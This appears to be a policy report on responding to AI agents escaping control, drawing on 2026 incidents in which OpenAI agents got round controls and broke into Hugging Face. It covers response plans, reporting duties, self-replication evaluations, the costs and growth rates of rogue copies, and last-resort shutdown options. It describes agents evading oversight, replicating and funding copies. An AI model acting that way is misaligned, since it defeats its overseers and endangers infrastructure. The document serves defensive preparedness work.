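OpenAI had part of its response ready beforehand, including a monitoring tool, on-call staff and an AI Safety Incident Response Plan. Its security team also knew how to rebuild a compromised system. To keep evidence, responders preserved the package store's storage when they took the store offline on 5 July, and saved the files that agents had left on an outside service before removing them from public view. In an update on 29 July, OpenAI (2026) said it had worked with outside advisers, including the security firm CrowdStrike, since the early days of the response.

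Much of the rest of the response looks improvised. In the technical report, OpenAI promises to define which behaviour requires escalation, which teams must take part, and who may pause work, isolate systems, notify victims and approve a restart, which suggests it had not settled these questions beforehand. The saved version that turned up on 29 July suggests that OpenAI had no complete list of where the model's weights were. Its contact with Hugging Face also came about by chance, first as a worried customer and then because responders had found stolen credentials.

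The conditions for restarting also came late. In July, agents were back on the internet within about a day after OpenAI restarted its cybersecurity tests. The company published its requirements for safety documents only in September, when frontier training was already paused. A restart is easier to judge fairly when nobody is waiting to resume work.

### The model that refused to help

Hugging Face had to investigate more than 17,000 recorded actions by the intruders. According to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), staff first turned to leading models hosted by other companies. The work involved submitting real attack commands, and the models' safeguards blocked the requests because they could not distinguish a defender from an attacker.

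The staff switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, and ran it on their own machines. The model helped them reconstruct the attack in hours instead of days, and running it locally kept the stolen credentials in the logs from going to another company. Fortune (2026) noted that the switch drew more attention than the attack.

Hugging Face advises other companies to choose and test such a model before an incident, but says it is not arguing against safeguards on hosted models. Developers could also approve known response teams in advance and give them accounts with fewer restrictions. Otherwise, they would have to check a stranger's identity under time pressure during an incident, and an attacker could pose as the victim.

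Because the intruders had moved through its systems over a weekend, the company also changed its alerts so that a serious one reaches a responder within minutes on any day.

### The contents of a plan

At least four parties need a plan for an AI release, because none can carry out the whole response alone. For example, a developer can stop its own runs, but only the cloud provider can freeze a machine an agent has rented from it.

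| | Developer | Cloud provider | Affected company | Government |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Two barriers lost, or any unauthorised contact with an outside system | A developer's warning, or activity on an account that its owner cannot explain | A break-in that appears automated | A report from any of the others |
| Who may order a stop | The engineer on duty | The security manager on duty, for named accounts | Whoever runs the affected service | A named official, within legal limits |
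| Contacts | Providers, software hosts, government | Large AI customers, other providers | Developers' emergency lines | Developers, providers, foreign counterparts |
| Evidence to keep | Logs, transcripts, the model version involved | Disk copies, traffic records | Access logs, files the agent left | An index of who holds what |
| Credentials to revoke | Every key the agent could read | Keys for the accounts involved | Every key on affected machines | Its own, if an agent reached its systems |
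| Search for copies | All stored versions, and outside services the agent used | Unexplained large files and running jobs | Files and programs the agent left | Providers the others cannot reach |
| Condition for restarting | A separate team has failed to repeat the release | The customer has regained control of its accounts | Rebuilt machines, new keys | Written reasons for lifting an order |
| Exercises | Unannounced, including at night | Yearly, with a developer | Yearly, with its own analysis model | Yearly, with several developers |

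The engineer on duty should be able to order a stop without asking anyone, as reactor operators can. A needless stop wastes some computing time, but a manager may take hours to wake up and understand the problem. OpenAI now allows the staff it pages to end an experiment.

Stopping the agent quickly can conflict with preserving evidence. If the engineer deletes a container, its memory is lost, including any record there of what the agent was doing. The plan should call for freezing the machine first if that takes only moments, and otherwise accept the loss of evidence. The weights are also evidence, since investigators may need to run the model again. OpenAI moved the saved versions into restricted storage and removed the other copies, which preserved the evidence but left the hazard in place.

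A government's power to order a stop is more controversial. The Progressive's *An AI Threat Looms, and We Are Not Prepared* (2026), an opinion piece by a student, says that no US government body can act on the incidents that companies report, and calls for legal authority to shut down a dangerous system as soon as a crisis begins. The Cato Institute's *The Emergency Need to Limit Emergency Powers* accepts that an AI emergency might justify such powers, but warns that governors might use laws written for floods and fires to suspend rules or seize property. It calls for an objective trigger and limits on scope and duration. Pennsylvania's voters limited duration in 2021, capping emergency declarations at 21 days unless the legislature extends them, but only after the governor had used the powers during the pandemic.

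Both worries are reasons to write a narrow power into law in advance. For instance, the law might let one official order a provider to suspend named accounts for 72 hours and require a court to approve any extension. That would be enough for most releases like those of 2026, though perhaps not for a system that had spread widely.

### A trial of the plan

To see where such a plan might fail, suppose an agent in a training run gets hold of a forgotten key to a cloud account. At 2 a.m. on a Saturday, it starts copying a small model, with eight billion weights, to a rented machine.

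- **Hour 0.** A monitor reports an unapproved credential and an outside connection. Two barriers are down, so the plan applies.
- **20 minutes.** The engineer on duty freezes every run of that kind, including those that look normal. By then 16 gigabytes have left, which is the whole file.
- **Hour 1.** She calls the cloud provider and the government's duty desk. The agent has also logged in to a software company, but the number in the plan reaches its sales office, which is closed until Monday.
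- **Hour 2.** The developer revokes its own keys. The provider suspends the rented account.
- **Hour 5.** Staff compare the size of the transfer with their list of stored models and identify the one that left. The provider finds the file, then discovers that the rented machine has sent it on to a second provider abroad.
- **Hour 9.** The second provider isn't in the plan. The government desk reaches it through a counterpart in that country.
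- **Hour 14.** Someone at the software company reads an email about the break-in. The company has a tested model of its own, so it can analyse its logs that afternoon.
- **Hour 30.** The second provider deletes the file, but its records can't show whether anybody copied it first.
- **Day 4.** The developer wants to resume. A separate team repeats the test and finds another forgotten key, so the restart waits.

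The early stop greatly limited the leak, even though the small model got out. At the same speed, waiting six hours for a manager would have let out 288 gigabytes, enough for a much larger model. The list of stored models also helped, because without it nobody would have known what to look for.

The contact list failed twice. An exercise would have revealed that one of the numbers belonged to a sales office, but no developer can list every provider in the world, so it needs the government desk to reach those that aren't on the list. The developer also can't be sure that its search has found every copy of the model, so it has to assume that one survives and tell the government what that model can do.

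### Recommendations to governments

In its 2025 report on loss-of-control emergencies, RAND recommends that developers write clear escalation protocols, train with them regularly and prepare containment measures that are fast and flexible. It asks governments to consider compulsory reporting, protect staff who raise concerns and keep track of large computing resources, which would help in a search for copies of the AI system. It also wants governments and developers to agree on what counts as loss of control, since otherwise they cannot agree on when an emergency begins.

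A year earlier, Wasil, Smith and colleagues (2024) had made ten recommendations to the US government in *AI Emergency Preparedness*, including a hotline whose staff can recognise an AI emergency, inspectors stationed inside AI companies, regular drills, and plans with preset triggers. In one of their scenarios, worried employees see a dangerous system being developed but do not know whom to call. A hotline is cheap, and it would have given the engineer in the hypothetical release someone to call at night.

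In September 2025, the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, published a report on Britain's readiness for AI security incidents. According to Whittaker, in *Preparing for AI Emergencies*, the Centre warns that the risk of major incidents, such as disruption to critical infrastructure, is growing as AI spreads. In February 2026, the Centre published a report on loss of control, which Longterm Wiki lists as *How the UK Government can govern the risk of loss of control*. Raj (2026), in *UK underprepared for major crises, needs to overhaul approach, warns report*, reports that a House of Lords committee found that Britain's emergency plans in general were largely out of date and did not allow for one crisis setting off another. The committee wants to make regular stress tests a legal duty for public bodies and private companies.

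China has gone further on paper. Its national emergency plan of February 2025 lists AI security alongside earthquakes and epidemics, and The Strategist calls it the first country to prepare explicitly for AI incidents at national level. Chinese guidelines sort AI incidents into ten categories and four levels of severity, and divide the response into four phases:

1. prevention and preparedness
2. monitoring and early warning
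3. response and rescue
4. recovery and reconstruction

In *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China*, Zhang, Kodama and colleagues (2026) propose that China require developers to test for catastrophic risks and to commit in advance to safety measures for each dangerous level of capability. This would strengthen the first two phases. They compare their focus to fire-resistant building codes rather than fire escapes, so the proposal adds little to the response. The existing guidelines cover the later phases, but mostly for ordinary security and content problems at public AI services.

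### Duties to report

Zhang and colleagues also summarise the main reporting rules in America and Europe.

| Rule | Status | Deadline for reporting |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
| New York's RAISE Act | Takes effect in January 2027 | 72 hours |
| EU Code of Practice | Voluntary, but developers that do not sign must show equivalent compliance with the AI Act | Two days for serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach |

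SB 53 allows 15 days to report other incidents, which The Progressive calls far too slow. The EU's five-day limit also applies if someone steals a model's weights from the developer or the model copies itself out. Under the Code, a report is not an admission of wrongdoing, so developers have one less reason to delay.

All three rules also require developers to publish or adopt a framework for managing severe risks. Those frameworks deal mainly with prevention, and none of the rules requires anything like a Seveso external plan.

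According to *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026), SB 53 would not have required a report on the Hugging Face incident. Under the law, a theft of weights or a loss of control is reportable only if it causes death or injury. A model deceiving its developer to get round controls is reportable only if this happens outside tests designed to provoke it and shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote the law, calls the omission a mistake.

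Chen (2026), in *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*, reports that OpenAI also wants the law to require developers to monitor models for serious incidents during training and testing, the stages in which its own agents escaped. Three weeks later, the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of failing to publish risk assessments it had promised, including some on loss of control. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*, reports the claim that this may break the existing law. Carlucci and colleagues had found that developers' public documents do not name anyone responsible for assessing catastrophic risks or for the quarterly summaries that the law requires.

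Shorter deadlines would have made little difference to the Hugging Face case. OpenAI announced the incident a day after recognising its agents' role, soon enough to meet any of these deadlines. The deadlines generally run from when the developer discovers an incident, so a company with poor monitoring can comply with the law and still report months after the harm.

### Tiers for releases and near misses

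Chemical companies report much smaller events. A widely used American standard sorts them into four tiers, and its top two depend on how much material escapes within an hour. The same scheme could work for AI:

| Tier | At a plant that stores ammonia | Possible AI equivalent | Example from OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | At least 200 kg escapes, or a release causes serious harm | An agent breaks into an outside system or uses a stranger's credentials, or weights leave | 11 July: agents break into Hugging Face's servers |
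| 2 | At least 20 kg escapes | An agent reaches the internet without permission but does no damage | 8 July: agents open a public web page |
| 3 | A safety valve has to open, or a smaller leak occurs | A barrier stops an attempt | 8 May: an agent tries to get online and fails |
| 4 | Inspections or training are overdue | Keys are too widely shared, or drills are overdue | Many runs share one credential |

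Companies publish figures for the first two tiers and use the other two internally to find weaknesses before they cause a serious release. The European rules set a much higher threshold for notifying the European Commission (10 tonnes for ammonia), but they also call for governments to report near misses that other sites could learn from.

On 26 May, OpenAI's agents found six credentials that Hugging Face users had exposed and used them to create a repository on the site. OpenAI has no evidence that this was connected to the July break-in. It would still have been a tier 1 event under this scheme, and a prompt report could have warned Hugging Face more than six weeks before the break-in.

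Fixed thresholds are harder to set for AI than for chemicals, because an AI release can't be measured by weight. A developer might also discourage staff from recording failed attempts to keep its incident count low. Chemical companies have the same incentive, which is one reason to keep the lower tiers out of public rankings.

### The case for independent investigators

After a serious air accident in the United States, the NTSB collects the evidence, publishes its findings and recommends changes. It can demand documents but cannot fine anyone, and courts cannot use its reports in claims for damages. The NTSB is separate from the FAA, which writes the safety rules, so it was free to criticise those rules after Flight 232.

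No AI investigator has comparable powers. METR and Redwood worked on terms that OpenAI set, which excluded the company's response. An independent board could have examined that response. It could also have obtained contracts and messages from Irregular and its customers to settle why the tests there had an open internet connection.

Senator Edward Markey has introduced a bill to create an independent board that would investigate major cybersecurity incidents, particularly those that affect critical infrastructure. ExecutiveGov's *Cybersecurity Bill Seeks Independent Cyber Incident Probe* describes a five-member board that could subpoena evidence and would have to publish its findings. The board would also run a voluntary, anonymous system for reporting near misses, but it would not regulate companies. Its remit might not cover an agent that seized its own developer's research computers, although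 other developers could learn a great deal from such a case.

The United States has tried a weaker version, the Cyber Safety Review Board, which it set up in 2022. The board could not compel evidence, and the government dismissed its members in January 2025, in the middle of an investigation. A board created by Congress would be harder to disband.

Developers could reasonably object that investigators would see trade secrets, or that staff would write less down if a subpoena might follow. Anonymous reporting helps with the worry about subpoenas. It works well in aviation, where NASA collects reports from a very large number of pilots and other staff, but only a few companies train the most capable AI models, so even an anonymous account of a near miss might identify its source. The board could reduce that risk by publishing reports together once a year, without the technical details that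 would identify a company.

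## When a system has spread: survival and last-resort measures

A developer can stop an AI system only on machines the developer controls. If copies are running on other people's machines, the outcome depends on whether the copies can keep themselves running and whether people can remove them faster than they multiply. None of the documented incidents of 2026 reached this stage, because the models' weights stayed where they were. The evidence about it comes from older malicious programs, laboratory tests and planning exercises.

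### What a copy needs to survive

A leaked or escaped AI system needs more than its weights to run. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) counts a replica as complete only if it includes the weights, the application code around the model and the software environment in which they run. A complete copy also needs computing power, electricity, usually a network connection, and a way to pay for them or take them unnoticed.

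Finding enough hardware is a serious obstacle to running the largest models. Nvidia's H100 processor has 80 gigabytes of memory, so a trillion-weight model of 2,000 gigabytes needs 25 of them just to hold its weights. At full load, those processors draw about 17 kilowatts, about as much as 14 average American homes. A less precise copy a quarter of the size still needs seven processors. A model with eight billion weights can run on a good gaming card, but it is much less capable, so the most dangerous models are the ones that can run in the fewest places.

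An escaped system has to pay for its computing power unless it steals it. *Self-Sovereign Agent* (2026) describes an agent that earns the money it runs on. Its income has to cover processing, storage and transaction fees, and it needs a reserve for periods when income falls short. Anything left over can pay for another copy. Suppose a copy costs $50 a day to run and earns $60, and a new copy costs $200 to set up. The surplus pays for one new copy every 20 days. If payment companies block some of its income and it earns only $45 a day, growth stops at once, but a $300 reserve keeps the copy running for another 60 days.

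According to Gruetzemacher's *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, an advanced system would need data centres, networks, power, autonomous robots and factories to operate worldwide. It could survive in one region with only some of these. The robots and factories would be needed to replace failed processors and repair power stations. People do nearly all of that work today, so a system that disabled human society would soon lose its supply of processors and power.

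A system can also survive by staying hidden. Its money and processors don't help it if people find every copy, but it may start again from one they miss.

### Copies made and copies removed

A population of copies grows if the copies multiply faster than people remove them. Let *b* be the number of new copies each copy makes per day, and *d* the fraction of copies that people remove per day:

*tomorrow's copies = today's copies × (1 + b − d)*

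The number of copies grows when *b* is larger than *d* and shrinks when *b* is smaller. Suppose there are 100 copies and each makes a new one every ten days, so *b* = 0.10 per day.

| | People remove 5% a day | People remove 15% a day |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 100 copies | 100 copies |
| After 30 days | 432 | 21 |
| After 90 days | About 8,070 | 1 |

A population of escaped copies can keep growing only if each copy makes, on average, more than one new copy before somebody removes it. Epidemiologists use the same rule for diseases. Suppose each copy makes a new one every ten days on average. If 5% of copies are removed each day, a copy lasts 20 days on average and makes two more in that time, so the population grows. If 15% are removed each day, a copy lasts less than seven days on average and makes about two thirds of a copy, so the population shrinks.

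The example assumes that the removal effort grows with the problem. A team with a fixed capacity can't catch up once copies are made faster than it can remove them. If it can remove 20 copies a day, that threshold is 200 copies, which make 20 new ones a day. A team that starts when there are 100 copies clears them in eight days. If it starts when there are 300, it faces more than 1,900 a month later. Left alone, 100 copies become more than 300 in 12 days, so a team that waits that long can no longer clear them.

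Both calculations assume that people can find the copies. A dormant copy doesn't multiply, but people searching for activity may miss it.

### Two worms that outran or outlasted their removal

A worm is a program that copies itself from computer to computer without anyone's help. On 2 November 1988 Robert Morris, a graduate student at Cornell University, released one onto the internet, which then linked about 60,000 computers. The worm checked whether a computer already had a copy, but about one time in seven it stayed anyway. This was often enough that copies piled up until the machines were too slow to use. A common estimate, little more than a guess, is that the worm reached 6,000 computers.

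Restarting a computer removed the worm, but neighbouring machines soon infected it again. Programmers at Berkeley, MIT and elsewhere analysed the worm and had fixes within about a day. By then many sites had disconnected from the network, which slowed the worm but also delayed its removal, because those sites did not receive the emails that explained what to do. During the first night, a friend of Morris had posted anonymous advice on stopping the worm, but the message was also delayed.

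The Conficker worm, which appeared in November 2008, outlasted efforts to remove it. Microsoft had released a fix a month earlier for the flaw it exploited, but many people had not installed it, and the worm infected millions of Windows computers. Each infected computer checked a changing list of web addresses for new instructions. Companies and researchers formed the Conficker Working Group, which took control of those addresses or had them blocked. When the worm's creators expanded the list from 250 to 50,000 addresses a day, the group persuaded internet registries around the world to help.

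The Conficker Working Group largely stopped the worm's creators from controlling it. The group could not clean the infected computers, because they belonged to millions of people, most of whom did not know their computers were infected. Two years after Conficker appeared, it was still on more than five million computers, and researchers still counted hundreds of thousands a decade after the outbreak.

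An AI agent might adapt by itself, which neither worm could do. Conficker's creators made every improvement to it. But Conficker took up less than a megabyte and ran on ordinary office computers, which cannot run today's most capable models. Its persistence is therefore a better guide to the survival of small models, or of malicious software that an agent leaves behind, than to the survival of a large model running on stolen processors.

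### Evidence on self-replication

In November 2024, METR published *The Rogue Replication Threat Model*, an early analysis by Josh Clymer, Hjalmar Wijk and Beth Barnes. They considered whether AI agents outside human control could earn money, obtain processors and avoid the authorities well enough to grow into a large population, and found no decisive barrier for sufficiently competent agents. Their argument concerned future systems, since the models of 2024 could not do most of these things reliably.

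AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* measures some of the skills a system would need to spread and survive. AISI built 20 tests, and the report gives results over time for 11 of them, which cover obtaining a model's weights, obtaining computing power, copying the model onto new machines and staying on them. The best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time. By summer 2025, two models succeeded more than 60% of the time. Models did best at obtaining money and computing power, and worst at copying themselves and keeping access to the new machines.

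These were controlled settings, often with simulated banks and cloud providers. A real system would have to complete the steps in sequence without anyone noticing. If it had a 60% chance of completing each of four steps, and the chances were independent, it would complete all four about 13% of the time. That figure would be higher if the system could try again after a failure, and lower if its failures alerted somebody.

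A low score is more informative than a high one. AISI reasons that a model probably cannot replicate by itself if it cannot do all the component tasks. But its *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report* cautions that even a perfect score would not show that a model could replicate in practice, or that it would try unprompted. Before the incidents of 2026, Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK's AISI finds* quoted the institute as saying that there was "not yet evidence" of spontaneous attempts.

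AISI's published results are also more than a year old. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (2026) claims in its title that models already have the ability and warns that even people with few resources may soon be able to deploy self-replicating agents.

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (May 2026) covers an earlier stage, when the agents are still inside an AI company. METR examined the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI to assess whether they could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. It considered what the agents could do, whether they might try, and whether the companies' safeguards would stop them. It concluded that the agents could plausibly start a small rogue deployment but could not make it highly robust against efforts to find and stop it. METR expected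 such deployments to become substantially more robust within months.

METR's *Progress Report* (2026) calls this the most rigorous independent assessment of catastrophic AI risks so far, but the terms favored the companies. Any company could withdraw without public notice before approving the use of its non-public information, and companies could remove details from the report. METR also admits that it left out some unflattering claims that it could not firmly defend and did not need for its main conclusion. Its finding concerns agents on company machines, so it provides little evidence about whether they could survive for months elsewhere.

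### Accidental and adversarial loss of control

Gruetzemacher divides the emergencies that people could still bring under control into two types. In an adversarial loss of control, a system intentionally works against human control. In an accidental one, people lose control because of how systems are connected or how much people depend on them. For example, trading programs might react to one another too fast for anyone to intervene, even though none of them is trying to escape.

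He recommends a different response to each. For an accidental emergency, he recommends circuit-breakers, which act automatically and are easy to reset. American stock exchanges already have one that normally stops trading for 15 minutes if the main share index falls 7% in a day. Electricity grids disconnect sections when the frequency strays too far from normal, and reactors shut themselves down. A circuit-breaker should also disconnect the system if the breaker itself fails.

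An adversarial emergency calls for officials to authorise increasingly severe measures and keep each one in force until they have verified that the system is no longer a threat. Lifting the measures quickly would be dangerous, because the system might be waiting for that.

Gruetzemacher grades both kinds of response by how much they disrupt infrastructure:

| Class | Escalation against an adversarial system | Circuit-breakers for an accident |
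|---|---|---|
| 0: no more than one data centre | Closer monitoring, isolation of particular systems, defensive AI | Automatic shutdown, limits on speed, human approval of decisions |
| 1: significant restrictions on infrastructure | Shutting down parts of the network, denying computing power, an international response | Emergency shutdown orders, dividing the national network, controls on computing |
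| 2: widespread emergency shutdown | Turning off power and production despite catastrophic damage | Simultaneous shutdowns in several countries, cutting links across borders |

One of his examples of a class 0 emergency, published in May 2026, closely resembles what happened at OpenAI two months later. In the example, an agent in a data centre uses unknown software flaws to attack outside systems, people notice, and its operator shuts it down. Such an event can do serious damage without justifying restrictions on the wider network.

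He also classifies adversarial systems by capability and spread. A weak system with no foothold is a nuisance. Modestly capable agents spread across cloud services and home devices are hard to remove because there are so many. A capable system that has just escaped and has no backups yet is very dangerous, but it still depends on a few machines that people can identify. The brief period before it establishes backups is the best time to act, for the same reason that the team in the earlier example had to start before the copies passed 200.

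The scheme works best when somebody can tell the two types apart, and Gruetzemacher acknowledges that he does not explain how. The Hugging Face incident had features of both. The agents deliberately got round OpenAI's controls, but they also drew one another in through the message board, much as trading programs react to one another. In either case, a cautious operator could trip the less disruptive circuit-breaker first, then treat the system as adversarial until evidence rules that out.

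He proposes that officials move up to class 1 or 2 measures once the damage from an incident exceeds a threshold about equal to the damage the measures themselves would do. If the system is still growing, waiting for that much damage wastes the period when a smaller measure might have worked. Officials would do better to compare the damage from acting with the damage they expect if they don't.

### Removing the threat before lifting restrictions

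Gruetzemacher uses "containment" for the step that stops an emergency from getting worse after the system has already left its original boundary. A second step, "threat neutralization", removes the cause of the emergency. He insists that neutralization must come before officials lift the restrictions, because otherwise the emergency may start again.

In the numerical example, one surviving copy is enough to restart the spread. The number of copies grows by 10% a day, so removing 15% a day leaves one of the original 100 after 90 days. If officials then declare success and stop looking, that copy becomes 100 again in about seven weeks. Similarly, the Conficker Working Group stopped the worm's creators from using the infected computers, but had to keep blocking the addresses it contacted for instructions because the worm was still on those computers.

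After an accident, the threat may be simple to neutralise. Engineers might switch off the service that let the systems react to one another, then restart everything in a restricted "safe mode" while they check it. But an adversarial system could leave dormant copies, or try to persuade people that it was harmless. To be nearly certain that it had gone, a government could replace the affected computers and network equipment, or keep the restrictions permanently. Gruetzemacher thinks governments are unlikely to replace the equipment unless the damage is already close to existential.

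### Three last resorts

RAND's *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025) assesses what the United States could do on its own, quickly and with global effect. It assumes an extreme case in which an AI system has spread around the world or soon will, and is about to cause a catastrophe. Vermeer leaves out local measures such as cutting the power to a data centre, although he expects them to be important in practice. Gruetzemacher peer-reviewed the paper, so his work and Vermeer's are not entirely independent.

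| Option | Feasibility | Side effects | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI tools that attack the rogue system | Speculative | The tools might get out of control themselves | They can defeat the system while people still control them |
| Shutting down the internet | Perhaps possible in part and for a time | Loss of payments, public safety systems and other essential services | The system cannot find other routes, and foreign operators comply |
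| Electromagnetic pulse | Effect on sheltered computers unknown | Widespread loss of power, possible nuclear war | It harms the AI more than it harms people, and nobody retaliates |

#### Software that hunts the system

A "hunter/killer AI" would search computers for the rogue system and delete it. "Digital vermin" would spread widely and use up the computing power that the rogue system needs. Both would have to break into computers, which Vermeer thinks is realistic because the technology would already exist if the rogue system had it.

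An AI sent to hunt a rogue system is hard to control. If people restrict it tightly, it may lose to an opponent with no restrictions, but giving it the same freedom may create a second rogue system. A built-in off switch would help people remove the hunter afterwards, though the rogue system might find the switch and use it. The hunter does have an advantage in computing power, because its owners could give it whole data centres while the rogue system has only what it can steal.

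Someone tried a primitive version of this in 2003. A worm called Welchia spread to computers infected with another worm, Blaster, then removed Blaster and installed Microsoft's fix. But Welchia generated so much traffic that it disrupted networks, including one used by the US Navy and Marine Corps.

Vermeer considers AI tools more likely to work than the other two options. Gruetzemacher would use them later in a crisis, to remove what is left of the system, because the tools cannot immediately cut off its power or computing.

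#### Shutting down the internet

An internet shutdown would aim to stop copies of the system from spreading and coordinating. The internet has no single off switch, so Vermeer considers three places to act: the companies that route traffic between networks, the directory that turns website names into numerical addresses, and the physical connections.

Many of the largest routing companies are probably outside the United States, so the US government would need foreign firms to cooperate within hours. The directory might be easier to shut down, because nine of the twelve organisations that run its central servers are American. But many other computers keep temporary copies, so it would take about a day for most lookups to fail. An AI system could also do without the directory by storing the numerical addresses it needs, because the names exist mainly for people's convenience.

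Disconnecting the cables would be the most thorough approach, but there are more than 1,000 internet exchange points, more than 600 active or planned undersea cables, and many private and satellite links. Shutting down the busiest exchange points and cable groups would disrupt most traffic but not stop all of it.

None of this would delete any copies of the system. People would still have to hunt them down and organise the search without the internet. Administrators had the same problem on a small scale in 1988.

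#### Electromagnetic pulse

A nuclear explosion high above the ground produces a pulse of energy that can damage electronics and power lines. Vermeer estimates that the pulse from one explosion would be strong over about 100,000 square kilometres. Covering a tenth of the world's land, about 15 million square kilometres, would therefore take around 150 explosions, with pauses between them for the atmosphere to recover.

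The electromagnetic pulse from nuclear explosions might not disable the computers running the AI system. A windowless building with metal walls weakens the pulse about tenfold, and large data centres may offer similar protection. Nobody can find out how well the weapon would work without using it. Even if the processors survived, the electricity grid might fail, which would hinder the AI system but also cut off power to hospitals, water pumps and the people trying to respond. Other nuclear powers might mistake the explosions for the start of a war. Vermeer concludes that the option may not be viable, and that cutting power to specific targets would probably be better where people can identify them.

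He also considers combining the options, for example by sending in AI tools first and then restricting the internet to slow any remaining copies, but even that might fail. He concludes more broadly that governments need to agree on coordinated local and national measures beforehand, and that the lack of good last resorts makes prevention more important. His paper does not show that every response would fail, because he left out the more modest ones.

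### The Robot Insurgency exercise

RAND has also run exercises on the decisions such a crisis would require. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four two-hour exercises that began in spring 2025. The 50 participants played senior members of the National Security Council advising the president. They included current and former US officials, but about two thirds were analysts.

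In the first half of the exercise, a cyberattack on vehicles, drones, robots and infrastructure had killed 26 people in Los Angeles, and nobody knew who was responsible. In the second half, set a week later, participants learned that uncontrolled AI agents had carried out the attack and were spreading around the world.

The participants' decisions depended heavily on who they thought was responsible. If China had attacked, they wanted to prepare for a conflict, perhaps over Taiwan. If the culprit was a rogue AI, they wanted China's help to secure networks. They could not easily do both, and a mistake in the first week might have ruined their chances in the second. The exercise may have been optimistic in allowing a week, since in July 2026 OpenAI took nine days to connect its own agents to the break-in at Hugging Face, even though it had the agents' logs.

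Participants also looked for steps that would make sense whoever was responsible. They suggested strengthening the defences of critical infrastructure and military communications, isolating data centres that might be compromised, and preparing to disable dangerous robots and vehicles. Smith and colleagues report that participants repeatedly wanted to shut down particular systems instead of everything at once, but did not know which systems were most vulnerable or whether the government could reach the companies that ran them.

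They asked for several things that did not seem to exist in the form they needed:

- a team that could analyse an unfamiliar AI model quickly, perhaps with help from AI companies
- communications that would still be trustworthy if the attacker had compromised the telephone network
- backup systems for finance, food and health care
- a private channel to China for this kind of emergency
- a plan for telling the public what to do

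They disagreed about the last of these. Some thought civilians might have to destroy dangerous machines themselves. Others feared that people would destroy equipment the country needed to recover.

The exercise shows which capabilities decision-makers would want, but not whether they would work. Participants invented many of their requests during a two-hour discussion, and the scenario assumed that the agents could spread worldwide. Smith and colleagues plan to run the exercise again with some of the requested capabilities in place, which would be a better test of their value.

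### When the cure is worse

A global shutdown could do more harm than the system it targets. Officials can make the comparison explicit. Let *p* be the probability that the threat is real, *H* the harm it would do if nobody acted, *e* the fraction of that harm the measure would prevent, and *C* the cost of the measure. Acting makes sense on average when:

*p × e × H > C*

Suppose a partial internet shutdown would cost $50 billion and the AI system would do $2 trillion of harm. If the shutdown would prevent 60% of the harm, it is worth ordering when the chance that the threat is real is just over 4%, but if it would prevent only 5%, that chance has to be above 50%. Whether the measure would work is therefore as important as whether the threat is real, though officials in a crisis will probably argue mostly about the threat. Vermeer doubts that any of his three options would reliably work,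 which is a strong argument against using them on weak evidence.

A simple average is also inadequate for judging measures that might start a nuclear war or cut off food and water for billions of people. Gruetzemacher wants very strong evidence and the highest political approval before anyone orders a class 2 shutdown, and generally opposes automatic triggers for such measures because a false alarm could be catastrophic.

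He makes an exception for emergencies that have left people unable to respond properly, when he thinks automatic triggers with extreme thresholds may be useful. He also suggests that operators may need instructions to shut down by default if they can't reach the people in charge. But an ordinary communications failure could then black out a country, and an attacker could cause such a failure on purpose. A safer default would apply only to measures that operators can quickly reverse, such as disconnecting one data centre.

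### An adversary that can read the plan

Governments and researchers publish much of their planning, and AI developers train models on large amounts of public text. A capable system could therefore know that officials plan to cut power to data centres, and could spread elsewhere first.

Gruetzemacher sees some benefit in this, because a system may be less likely to attempt a takeover if it knows that people could survive and respond. This deterrence works only on a system that weighs such consequences and believes the threat, and it would not prevent an accident.

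Plans also differ in how much they depend on secrecy. Hidden monitoring points are useless once an opponent knows where they are, but a switch that a person has to turn by hand still works if everyone knows where it is, provided the system can't persuade or impersonate someone with access to it. Gruetzemacher proposes measures that don't depend on secrecy. Power stations would keep a physical shutdown that nobody can override through a network, and restarting them would require two people on site. Robots would stop unless their hardware regularly received permission from equipment under human control.

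Governments can therefore publish the general approach and the legal limits on it, and keep contact details, passwords and monitoring methods secret.

### Whether current systems could persist

The evidence mostly suggests that current systems would struggle to survive on their own. AISI found that models were weakest at the late stages of replication, and METR thought rogue deployments would not be robust. The largest models also need hardware that is expensive and fairly easy to trace. A government would waste its money by spending heavily on electromagnetic weapons to fight today's models.

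There are still two reasons to prepare. The first is that METR expected rapid change, while governments take years to strengthen power grids or negotiate with other countries. The second is that a criminal group or a state that stole a model's weights could supply the processors, money and hiding places that the model could not obtain alone, so the model's weakness at persisting would hardly matter.

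It makes sense to start with the easiest measures. Gruetzemacher argues that companies and governments could install many circuit-breakers now with little political difficulty, whereas preparing for escalation requires national security laws and authority. Most of the smaller circuit-breakers would also help against the kinds of releases that have already happened.

### Food, power and medicine

Resilience, the ability of a society to keep functioning when its systems fail, partly answers each objection. It lowers *C*, the cost of a shutdown. If backup supplies cut the cost of the example's internet shutdown from $50 billion to $25 billion, the required probability for the weaker measure would fall from 50% to 25%, and a false alarm would do half as much damage. Gruetzemacher expects leaders to be more willing to act if they know the public can cope with the consequences.

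Resilience is also useful if no AI system ever spreads. A hospital with its own generator and a stock of essential drugs can cope better with a storm, a war or an ordinary cyberattack. A food distributor that can take orders and payments on paper is less vulnerable to a long network failure. *Hardening against AI takeover is difficult but we should try* similarly argues that protecting infrastructure would also help against terrorists, hostile states or a company that used an obedient AI to seize power. Jackson (2026), in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, treats resilience as a core part of a competitive national AI strategy rather than a hindrance.

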